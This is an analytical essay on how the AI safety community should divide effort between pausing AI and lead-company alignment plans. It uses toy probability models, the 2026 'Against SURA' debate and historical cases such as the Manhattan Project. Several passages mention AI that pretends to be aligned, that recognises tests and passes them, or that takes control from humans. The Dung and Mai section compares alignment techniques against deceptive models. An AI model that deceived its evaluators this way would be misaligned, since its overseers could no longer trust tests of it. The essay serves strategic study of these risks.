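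The diversity of AI research topics stagnated during the AI boom, even though 94% of the AI papers studied dated from after 2012. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. It focused more on methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, and less on other methods, ethics and applications such as health.

Klinger and colleagues feared that the field would lock itself into deep learning before the method's weaknesses were clear. A technology that gains an early lead attracts investment, trained staff and suitable equipment, which make it still more attractive. Deep learning was itself once held back by this process. Many of its main ideas date from the 1950s to the 1980s, but they became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to chips designed for video games.

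This history supports both sides of the argument about concentration. A neglected approach turned out to be far better than it had looked, and then improved rapidly when the field concentrated on it. Klinger and colleagues measured how concentrated the field became, but not whether it would come to regret this, and nobody knows what the rival methods would have achieved with the same money.

Later studies have mostly found further narrowing. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, analysed nearly 500,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that attention spread more evenly across 150 topics until about 2012, then became more concentrated, a shift they link to deep learning. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, report that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, changed research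 priorities at leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the wording and technical terms of papers from 2015 to 2025. Unlike physics and mathematics papers, computer science papers became steadily more alike throughout the period, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI, a shift that began well before ChatGPT.

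These results are compatible with stagnating diversity within AI, because computer science as a whole becomes narrower if AI takes up more of it, even when AI research stays as varied as before. Such measures can also mislead. Bekkerman and colleagues found that most of the apparent convergence among biomedical papers came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions.

Evidence closer to AI safety is more mixed. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that most topics kept a stable share of the papers between 2022 and 2025. Among preprints, the shares for security risks and alignment problems rose, while those for bias and models' ability to generalise fell. The total number of papers was growing fast, so research on bias may have grown even as its share fell. None of these studies covers AI safety as a separate field. Researchers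 could apply the same methods to AI safety papers, but they would miss campaigning, policy work and whatever companies keep private.

### Where AI safety differs from the models

Researchers in these models can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Kitcher assumes that any answer the chemists find is recognisably right or wrong. In a second model, about competing theories, he assumes that a theory which overcomes all its known problems is correct, an assumption he calls very optimistic. It is a dangerous assumption for alignment, because a method might pass every test on current AI systems and then fail on one that recognises the tests. People may learn whether the method works only after they have relied on it to control a superintelligence, and if it fails, they may be unable to act on what they have learned.

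More testing may then make the problem worse. Suppose X passes 80% of tests on current models but has only a 30% chance of working on superintelligence, while Y passes 50% of the tests and has a 60% chance of working. Even if the community keeps testing both, it will grow more confident in X. To discover the mistake, somebody has to design tests that better predict whether an approach will work on superintelligence. If nobody can, the community might still keep working on Y in case X fails, though how to divide a fixed budget between them is a separate question.

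Without clear results, Kitcher's selfish chemists would also lose the prize that attracts them to guesswork. A researcher who works on an unpopular approach to alignment may be right and never get the credit, because the proof comes too late or not at all. Meanwhile, grants and jobs depend on what other people think of the approach, which gives researchers a reason to join the popular one.

Parts of a plan can still provide early feedback. People can observe whether companies keep their commitments, whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre in an exercise, or whether voters support a slowdown. This feedback is useful, but it makes plans harder to compare. A plan with many observable steps will have visible failures, while theoretical work that promises results in twenty years may have none. A community that judges plans only by counting failures could abandon the one it understands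 best.

A bigger difference is that AI safety researchers may not get a second attempt. Ulcer researchers wasted decades and many patients suffered, but doctors could prescribe antibiotics once they knew about the bacteria. If AI takes control from humans because a plan fails, nobody will be able to try the alternatives. Choosing the wrong approach is therefore much worse than in the models, where researchers lose some successes and carry on.

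The danger also makes it risky to delay agreement. Rosenstock and colleagues' rings of 100 researchers were slightly more reliable but took about a hundred times as many rounds to agree. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years may reasonably prefer a quick decision with a somewhat higher risk of error. A successful pause would weaken the case for a quick decision by giving researchers time to test more approaches. A community could therefore concentrate its political effort on a pause plan and still end up with more varied technical research, as long as it kept funding that research during the campaign.

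The success rates of approaches to AI safety can also change, whereas they stay fixed in the example and in Zollman's simulations. Early failures may stop being good evidence against an approach, as happened with deep learning when suitable chips became available. For a similar reason, the 2024 plan included preparing ambitious interpretability research for AI systems to do later. People who rejected a research agenda because it would take humans decades have a reason to reconsider it when AI can do much of the work.

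## When pursuing one plan damages another

An approach that loses grants or researchers to a popular plan may get them back later, but it can be harder to recover if the plan directly undermines it. Suppose a donor stops paying for alignment research at a careful AI company and funds a campaign for a treaty instead. Another donor can replace the money. But if the campaign persuades the company to stop training advanced models while its rivals continue, the company may lose the technical lead its safety plan depended on, which donors can't restore.

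Lead plans can also damage pause plans, because a company racing to stay ahead may make a treaty harder to reach. In the autumn of 2026, people in AI safety argued publicly about which of these dangers was worse.

### The case against stopping alone

The dispute began on 31 October, when Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticised a group of ideas that he named "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". By his account, people who hold these ideas make three demands. Safety-minded AI companies must stop, even if the race continues without them. Employees who worry about AI should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI development, even if they expect a rival such as China to carry on. He objects that people making these demands have no plan for what happens if the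 race continues.

Alexander thinks a long global pause offers the best chance of survival and wants people to work hard for one. But as Mowshowitz summarises the argument, a pause probably won't happen, so in many of the futures that go well, a lead plan worked.

According to Alexander, for a lead plan to work, companies that take alignment seriously need to be as far ahead as possible, have good alignment teams and be willing to use their lead. They should use it as late as they can, so that their researchers can study AI systems just short of superintelligence. A company with a six-month lead has six months for this work. If it stops now and its rivals don't, they will overtake it before those systems exist.

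An appeal to conscience also works best on people who already worry about AI, so the companies that lose staff to such a campaign are likely to be the more careful ones.

Alexander recalls that until about 2023, most of the community thought a pause was unlikely and prepared for lead plans. ChatGPT then drew public attention to AI, and he thinks people were right to put more effort into a pause. He now believes they have gone too far. Some newcomers think lead plans are a plot to speed up AI, and some older members treat them as long discredited.

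Mowshowitz denies that there is a consensus for working only on a pause. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* claims that most of the money goes to surviving the race. Even if that is true, Alexander could be right about opinion, since online discussion can turn against lead plans while their supporters still pay most salaries.

### How much a step must gain

A step could make a pause more likely but a good outcome less likely if no pause happens. If p is the chance of a pause, A the chance of a good outcome with a pause, and C the chance of one without a pause, the overall chance of a good outcome is pA + (1 − p)C.

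If the step raises p by g and lowers C by d, the overall chance becomes (p + g)A + (1 − p − g)(C − d). This is an improvement only if:

g(A − C) > (1 − p − g)d

The left side is the benefit of a pause in some futures that would otherwise not have had one, and the right side is the damage in the futures that still have no pause.

Suppose the chance of a pause (p) is 0.1, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.8 with a pause (A) and 0.4 without one (C). The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.44, and about four fifths of it comes from futures without a pause. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point. To improve the overall chance, a step that lowers C by 0.05 must more than double the chance of a pause, from 0.10 to above 0.20. If the step raises the chance of a pause by only 0.02, the overall chance falls to about 0.40.

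The table shows how the required gain changes with C and d, keeping p at 0.1 and A at 0.8.

| Chance of a good outcome without a pause (C) | Damage to that chance (d) | Required gain in the chance of a pause (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.01 | more than 0.022 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | more than 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | more than 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | more than 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | more than 0.016 |

People who expect a race to end badly have less reason to protect lead plans. If C is 0.1, a step that does damage of 0.05 needs a gain of only 0.06. Even that threshold may be too high, because it assumes the step destroys half of C, up from an eighth when C was 0.4. If the step still destroyed an eighth, as in the last row, a gain of 0.016 would be enough.

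The chance of a pause affects the result much less. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance of something like AI 2040's Plan A at 5–20%. Across that range, with C at 0.4 and d at 0.05, the required gain varies only between about 0.11 and 0.09.

Nobody has measured g or d for any real step, so the formula cannot settle the dispute. But it helps show what Alexander and his critics disagree about.

### Whether stopping does any damage

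Mowshowitz replied on 2 November. He accepts that helping a pause plan can hurt a lead plan, but thinks the actions people actually argue about often don't have this effect. In his view, raising public awareness, educating politicians, developing verification technology and persuading companies to take alignment seriously help both kinds of plan, though not equally. For example, a device that lets one country check another's data centres could also let two careful companies check each other during a joint pause. If a step doesn't damage lead plans, d is zero, and any increase in the chance of a pause makes the step worthwhile.

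He also distinguishes between fully carrying out a strategy and doing slightly more of it. If every careful company closed, nobody would be left to carry out a lead plan. C might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the chance of a pause, p, would have to rise by 39 percentage points to compensate. An employee who is thinking of quitting faces a much smaller choice. With the same numbers, a very small step is worthwhile if it raises p by more than about 2.25 times as much as it lowers C. Mowshowitz expects reasonable calls to stop to help even lead plans, though he is unsure, and he thinks extreme ones could do harm.

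One recent resignation shows how much attention quitting can attract. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, describes Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee who left in September. Coxon believed there was a real chance that a self-improving AI would lead to human extinction. Yglesias thought little of the news at first, but it became a national story after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

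Anthropic lost one employee, and millions of people may have heard Coxon's warning. But the breach helped make the warning news, and a tenth resignation would probably get less coverage. It is also unclear whether the story made a pause more likely.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander and thinks that shaming employees does further harm. If campaigners say that no decent person would work for an AI company, the companies may decide that warnings about danger are a ploy by people who would oppose AI anyway. Decker compares this to climate change, which some people denied because they feared the policies that admitting it would lead to. If he is right, a hostile campaign could make a voluntary slowdown less likely and companies less careful. Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent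 of it.

### A pause that can end

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause, and admits this deep in the essay. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a conditional pause. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. It would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

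The company would define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It would then invite other companies and governments to help strengthen the definition.

This kind of pause would probably damage a lead plan less than closing the company would. If it lowered C by 0.01 instead of 0.05, the chance of a pause would need to rise by a little over two percentage points instead of ten. The company would still lose some of its lead, and it would do the alignment research now, with weaker systems than the ones Alexander wants researchers to study.

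A company could instead promise to pause only if others did. This may seem easier because the company gives up nothing unless the others act. Irving replies that the evidence about whether rivals had paused would be ambiguous, and companies rarely act on such evidence. For example, a rival might stop its largest training run but continue with hundreds of small experiments. Irving's own proposal doesn't entirely avoid this problem. The company would still have to judge whether enough others had followed before resuming, and if it were losing customers, it would have an incentive to conclude that too few had.

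More limited steps use up very little of a lead, so they do little damage to a plan that depends on one, but they also gain little time. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an experimental 14-day wait between developing a new model and using it for AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waiting 14 days throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland also estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, since he thinks his group's model underestimates the effect. If such steps make a general pause more likely, they do so mainly by showing that a company is willing to slow down.

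The AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland works, has a much larger proposal, which is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race, alongside efforts to slow China down. Alexander's complaint that supporters of stopping have no plan for what to do if the race continues therefore doesn't apply to this proposal.

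### How good each future would be

Some people disagree about A and C, the chances of a good outcome with and without a pause. Alexander and most of his critics assume a pause would improve the odds. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In wolajacy's view, AI has advanced quickly because investment has grown quickly, and a pause would probably frighten investors so badly that the field would struggle to restart.

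For someone who agrees, A is lower than C, and making a pause more likely is harmful even if it does not damage any lead plan.

Katja Grace, who led the 2024 survey of AI researchers, disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks there is little risk that the world would stop developing AI for far too long, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. She compares this fear to that of someone on fire who refuses water in case they never get warm again. She also thinks that too little regulation is far more dangerous than too much, and that getting the public involved is not very dangerous.

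Decker argues that a pause lasting until someone solves alignment would never end, because nobody will ever be able to prove that an AI isn't secretly plotting. That objection is weaker against Irving's proposal, because training would resume if other companies carried on. Decker also thinks that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone within the next three years, and that careful companies would waste their lead by pausing now. People who want companies to pause eventually could accept this argument, but only if they share his confidence about the next three years.

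Other critics think that plans to spend a lead on alignment have too little time to work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to spend on alignment when it matters. Lifland doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI speeding up the research. If Anthropic has only a month, its plan may already be so unlikely to work that a pause could do it little harm. But even a brief pause could use up a lead that short, which would make Irving's proposal harder to reverse.

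People can narrow some of these disagreements by talking. Herd and cousin_it came much closer to agreeing while writing *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), privately exchanging and revising their statements until both were content to publish.

### Damage from lead plans to pause plans

On 28 November Vitalik Buterin argued that lead plans are themselves a way of racing. He compared Alexander's position to an openly nationalistic message from an American technology entrepreneur. Alexander's version sounds wiser and more careful, but Buterin thinks the two positions amount to the same thing, since both come from people who believe that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good side, and that they should therefore build it first.

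Buterin judges the plan by a version of the Golden Rule that says to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He found a similar idea in Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. A race is more like violence in this respect, because any company or country that considers itself responsible can give the same reasons for speeding up. Buterin has only medium confidence in his argument and distrusts anyone who has more.

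Suppose two companies each believe they are the careful one, and each speeds up by three months to gain a lead. The gap between them stays the same, but dangerous AI arrives three months sooner, so both have less time for alignment research instead of the extra time they expected. Alexander's lead plan partly allows for this, because the careful companies would agree among themselves to pause and use their joint lead. But they would have to reach that agreement after years of competing.

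The earlier test also works in reverse. If a step raises C by c but lowers the chance of a pause by h, it is worth taking only if:

(1 − p + h)c > h(A − C)

With the original numbers, a step that raises C by 0.01 is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a pause by less than about 0.023. A step that raises C by 0.05 would be worthwhile even if it removed all chance of a pause, since the overall chance of a good outcome would rise from 0.44 to 0.45. If C starts at 0.1 instead of 0.4, raising it by 0.05 is worthwhile only if the step lowers the chance of a pause by less than about 0.07.

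These results favour lead plans partly because p, the chance of a pause, is so low. If p were 0.5 and C were 0.4, a step that raises C by 0.05 could lower p by no more than about 0.07 and still be worth taking. And p depends partly on what influential people say. If they all treat a pause as hopeless and prepare for a race, they make a pause less likely.

In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei wrote in his November essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". A government that wanted to refuse negotiations could cite him, and his opinion may carry particular weight because Anthropic, his company, is known for taking the danger seriously. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

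The same essay also supports compulsory outside testing, a government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Officials who learned to enforce those rules would have some of the skills needed to enforce a pause. CA23 argues, in Anthropic's favour, that commercial success gives a company influence over policy. A lead plan could therefore make a pause more or less likely, depending on which policies the leading company uses its influence to support.

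### Lesser evils and moral prohibitions

Alexander's answer to Buterin, which Pace quotes, is that he also prefers a bargain in which everyone stops. But if people try their hardest to reach one and fail, he doesn't think their next step should be to press the better side to surrender. He gives four analogies:

- He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil in American politics, and would not ask their candidates to withdraw so that the Republicans win.
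- He opposes war but would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army.
- He would welcome a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.
- He dislikes Twitter but stays on it, because if honest people left, worse people would dominate public debate.

Alexander admits that none of these is perfect. On 3 December Pace offered analogies in which joining the contest is itself the crime. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens prepares to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its rival is building one and its staff are more upstanding than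 the rival's. Pace asks whether an employee should stay or quit and condemn both companies.

The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Democratic victory or a successful Ukrainian defence would not kill everyone, whereas Pace's careful company would still have built a doomsday device. Alexander's nuclear example is closer to Pace's, but a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, while a company that builds a superintelligence it can't control may never get to choose how to use it.

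The analogies also differ in who can stop the contest. In Pace's analogy, the Mexican government could arrest both groups, which resembles a world where governments can impose a pause. Ukrainian soldiers can't rely on anyone to end the war for them, as in a world where no pause is coming. To that extent, Alexander and Pace still disagree about p and C.

No estimate can settle for everyone whether to work at a company like Pace's doomsday company. Some people hold the deontological view that it is wrong to help build something that might kill everybody, whatever the consequences of refusing. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 0.40 to 0.44 would not persuade them to stay at an AI company, just as most people would not join a criminal gang to make it slightly less violent. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, but he thinks that racing to build superintelligence under present conditions looks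 wrong by that standard. He also argues that anyone helping to build it needs a very good reason not to stop.

Such a rule leaves some choices open. It would forbid training the dangerous system, but it is less clear whether it would forbid alignment research meant to make that system safer. Alexander describes his opponents as telling both the people who train the system and the alignment researchers to quit. A person could also refuse to work for an AI company and still use the calculation to decide whether to urge others to leave, since campaigning doesn't involve building anything.

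### Political risk that organisations share

One plan can also damage another because outsiders blame both for the same mistake. Leicht (2025), in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, argues that AI safety organisations working on policy resemble each other so closely that politicians treat them as a single movement. He says this is partly because a few funders chose which organisations to support and a small group of connected leaders decided which ideas to pursue. He thinks this was a sound strategy when hardly anyone else took AI seriously.

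Leicht's main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. Some organisations gambled on getting it past a party establishment friendly to the technology industry. Leicht writes that most safety organisations suffered when this backfired. He contrasts this with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, whose actions brought a backlash against some climate organisations but not against others with a clearly different focus.

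Suppose ten organisations each take a political gamble with a 10% chance of ending in disgrace. If outsiders can tell the organisations apart, on average one will suffer, and it is almost impossible for all ten to suffer at once. But if outsiders blame all of them for any failure, there is a 65% chance that all ten will suffer.

Organisations that share risk in this way have to be cautious, so some useful strategies become too dangerous for anyone to try. Leicht describes two that conflict. Safety advocates could prepare for a disaster by earning the trust of national security officials, or they could ally with workers who fear losing their jobs to AI. Allying with the workers might make the officials suspicious. Separate organisations could pursue both strategies, but only if officials believed they were really separate.

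Scientists can lose credibility in the same way. When well-known researchers work closely with campaigners, opponents can dismiss them as partisans and ignore what they say about the technology. The scientists' warnings then become less useful to everyone, including people who want a different policy from the campaigners.

Leicht's remedy is for organisations to specialise and to disagree with one another publicly, provided the disagreements are real. By this reasoning, the argument over *Against SURA* may have had a useful side effect. A politician angry about a protest outside an AI company can now find many pages of evidence that some safety researchers opposed the protesters' demands. But most of that evidence is on LessWrong and personal blogs, which few politicians read.

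Rallying around one plan would weaken this protection. An organisation that had publicly endorsed AI 2040, for example, might share the blame if a negotiation with China failed embarrassingly, even if it had spent all its money on something else. Leicht accepts that a more varied movement would be less unified, and that a treaty may need a unified front. He also expects specialised organisations to find money more easily, because groups working on labour or national security can approach donors who would never fund AI safety as such.

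## When concentrating effort is worth the cost

Whether a community should concentrate on one plan depends largely on how much each plan could achieve with half the effort. A treaty may need a unified front, which Leicht's more varied movement would lack, but ten small research teams may lose nothing by working separately.

### Gradual returns and thresholds

Suppose a community has 10 units of effort to divide between two plans and needs only one plan to succeed. Each plan independently has a 0.5 chance of being workable. An unworkable plan fails no matter how much effort it gets. A workable plan with x units of effort succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−0.1x), so the first unit adds about 0.095 to its chance of success and the tenth adds about 0.039.

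If all ten units go to one plan, the chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 0.316. If two plans get five each, each has a 0.197 chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.355.

Splitting the effort helps only because the community might otherwise put everything into a plan that could never have worked. Diminishing returns alone don't explain the gain. If both plans were certain to be workable, the community would have a 0.632 chance of success whether it split its effort or concentrated it, because each unit of effort would reduce the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion in either plan.

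Other plans need a critical mass, like some of the methods Kitcher considered. Suppose a workable plan succeeds with probability 0.6, but only if it has at least 8 units. Concentrating then gives a 0.30 chance of success, and splitting gives no chance. If the threshold is 5 units, both plans can reach it, and splitting is much better.

| How a plan responds to effort | All 10 units on one plan | 5 units on each plan |
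|---|---|---|
| Gradually; each plan has a 0.5 chance of being workable | 0.316 | 0.355 |
| Gradually; both plans are certainly workable | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Needs at least 8 units; 0.5 chance of being workable | 0.30 | 0 |
| Needs at least 5 units; 0.5 chance of being workable | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Splitting effort gains about four percentage points if returns are gradual but loses thirty if there is a threshold of 8. A community unsure which case it faces should therefore concentrate its effort if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the threshold is 8.

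The best split of effort also depends on each plan's chance of being workable. With gradual returns, if one plan has a 0.5 chance, the other should get some of the ten units only if its chance is above about 0.27.

A larger budget can remove the need to choose. With 16 units, the community could give both plans the 8 units each needs and have a 0.51 chance of success. The main funders on Manifund's list expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so a campaign that needed $50 million to have any effect would use less than 3% of that. Experienced people are harder to find than money, so the community might still have to choose if a plan needs fifty former diplomats.

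### Plans that fail for the same reason

Splitting effort protects a community only if the plans can fail separately. In the example with gradual returns, if both plans are workable in exactly the same futures, splitting gives a 0.316 chance of success, the same as concentrating. If exactly one is workable and nobody knows which, splitting gives 0.393.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, and disaster requires all ten to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%. If half of each technique's failures come from one cause that defeats them all, the chance can't fall below 5%, however many techniques a company adds.

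Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in AI capabilities or models that pretend to be aligned. Three of the techniques require few resources and fit easily into current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, so a company that used them all would have less protection than if the techniques had different weaknesses.

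AI debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It would probably not catch early deception, but it avoids several of debate's weaknesses. Both could still fail if models learn to behave well only in situations like those in training, a weakness shared by six of the seven techniques.

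Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and describe them as exploratory. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for unusual reasons to a more reliable one that has the same weaknesses as the leading techniques. By this reasoning, a funder with twenty alignment grants may have a less varied portfolio than a funder with one alignment grant and one grant for treaty work. A treaty can fail because governments refuse to sign it, which has little to do with whether human ratings can train an honest AI.

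### Neglected plans

These examples treat the community as one decision-maker with a budget to divide. Most donors and researchers instead decide where to add a little money or work to what others are already doing. One reader of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that this choice should depend more on how neglected each possibility is than on how likely people think it is.

Suppose 30 units already go to surviving the AI race and 5 to stopping it. A donor thinks surviving the race has a 0.6 chance of being workable, and stopping it only 0.2. With the same gradual returns as before, another unit for surviving the race raises the overall chance of success by about 0.26 percentage points, while another unit for stopping it adds about 0.50. The donor should support the plan they consider less likely to be workable, because the other already has most of the support it can use.

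This advice can reverse when a plan needs a minimum amount of funding to work. If stopping the race achieves nothing with fewer than 8 units, a donor who takes it from 5 to 6 has wasted the money unless at least two more units follow. Rallying can solve this, because three donors can reach 8 if each promises to give one unit on the condition that the others do too. This is a better reason to rally around a neglected plan than around one that already has most of the money.

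### Short deadlines

Short deadlines leave no time to try plans one after another, which is a reason to pursue several at once. But they can increase the number of people each plan needs. Suppose a project needs 100 researcher-years and its researchers can divide the work freely. Ten people can finish it in ten years, so a field of 60 could run six such projects. If the deadline is two years away, the project needs 50 people, and the field can finish only one.

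*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of AI regulation, has a similar threshold. It models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and researching safety. A regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly risk of losing control of AI will stay below a limit. To keep a rival from taking the lead, it also wants to guarantee that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

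Without protection, the most capable model in this scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety, this would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The company has 30 months, counting 18 months of normal development and the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were only half as productive, the company would need more than 34 months and could not keep both promises, however it divided its computing power.

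Gan's proposed policy also concentrates effort, but only temporarily. The company first puts everything into safety research, then follows its original development schedule, starting late. Its computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so it needs a smaller share to develop new models at the original pace and can use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which the policy delivers both promised results, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed and the productivity Gan assumes. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

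These figures are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But the model shows why pausing and alignment research can depend on each other. A slower schedule reduces risk only if researchers learn something useful in the extra time. Otherwise, it adds months in which dangerous systems are already running. A community that rallied around a pause and let alignment research shrink might gain the extra time but have too few people able to use it.

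### Nelson's parallel prototypes

Pursuing several plans costs less if a community can test them before fully funding them. The economist Richard Nelson illustrated this in 1961 with a hypothetical fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out the numbers.

Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and turning it into a working aircraft takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and then finish the best one.

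| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

In Nelson's analysis, building two prototypes is quicker and cheaper than building one, because the second costs $10 million but often saves the air force from finishing a poor design. If avoiding a month of delay is worth $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that people should hesitate to call competing efforts wasteful.

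Scherer objects that Nelson left out the strategy in the last row, in which the air force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor. This costs less than any of the parallel strategies but takes longer. With these numbers, building two prototypes at once is worth the extra money if saving a month is worth more than about $0.5 million. In Scherer's own models, it is also better to try more approaches when success would be more valuable and when each approach is less likely to work.

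In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel work when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. If each prototype cost $40 million, a second would add $28 million to the expected cost and save only about seven months. The benefits also shrink as the number of approaches grows. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) reports that RAND researchers found few projects gained much from more than three or four approaches.

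Many AI safety plans have parts that are cheap to prototype. A small team can build a device for monitoring AI chips, or test a method for catching deceptive models on current models. Whole plans are harder to test. A lead plan needs a company that can compete with the largest developers, and a country can't test a treaty by ratifying a tenth of it. Nelson's prototypes also give reliable results, while tests of alignment methods on current AI systems may not.

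### Many routes to the atomic bomb

Nelson's example of parallel research was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders concentrated on one goal but pursued several approaches at once.

An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate, or plutonium, which had to come from reactors that nobody had yet built. In May 1942 James Conant, who led the committee of scientists in charge, wrote that five methods of producing the material looked equally promising. He warned that abandoning some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Later that month the committee recommended pushing every method it reviewed as fast as possible. *Continuing Efforts on Isotope Separation*, a history of the decision, says the committee did this because it couldn't identify a favourite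 and had plenty of money.

According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, General Leslie Groves soon narrowed the Manhattan Project's options and dropped the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes. Conant had called it the "weakest horse", but the Nuclear Museum describes a long and bitter struggle to end the work, because supporters kept trying to revive it. Scherer notes that the centrifuge later became poorer countries' preferred method. Groves may still have been right to drop it, since he needed a method that would work within about three years.

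According to *Isotope Separation Methods*, the committee also briefly considered that autumn backing only the physicist Ernest Lawrence's electromagnetic method, which was then in the lead.

By the middle of 1944, none of the project's separation methods had enriched uranium enough for a bomb, and tests had shown that the main bomb design would not work with plutonium. Lenfle describes how the alternatives rescued both the uranium and plutonium routes. The project had rejected thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using heat, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy. Groves quickly had a plant built. The project then stopped treating the methods as competitors and passed uranium through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and Lawrence's method in turn.

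A small team had been working on implosion, a backup design for a plutonium bomb, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised his staff around it within two weeks. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used the implosion design.

Thermal diffusion was available in 1944 partly because an organisation outside the project had kept funding it. In AI safety, a funder who doesn't share the favourite plan's assumptions could likewise fund an approach that most of the community has rejected.

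But the Manhattan Project was also a severe case of crowding out. In *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (Groueff, 1965), Conant recalled that Groves's need for labour and materials had to take priority over many important parts of the war effort. Some senior officials thought the country was throwing resources away. Conant also stressed that the committee had recommended its programme only if the urgency justified the cost, which he thought only the president could judge.

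Nobody in AI safety has that authority. The project's scientists also knew what they were trying to make and could measure how much of it each plant produced, whereas people working on AI safety disagree even about whether to build superintelligence. The project is a famous success, and wartime programmes that spread their money across several approaches and still failed get less attention.

### Choosing without agreed odds

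The examples so far assume that people agree on the chance that a plan is workable, but under deep uncertainty they don't. Suppose a community can put all its effort into a pause, put it all into alignment research, or split it between the two. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for each choice if a pause is feasible and if it is not.

| Choice | Pause feasible | Pause not feasible | Largest regret |
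|---|---|---|---|
| All on pausing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| All on alignment | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Split | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

With these invented numbers, alignment research is less successful when a pause is feasible. This could happen if governments would agree to a pause only after accidents had shown that AI was very hard to control.

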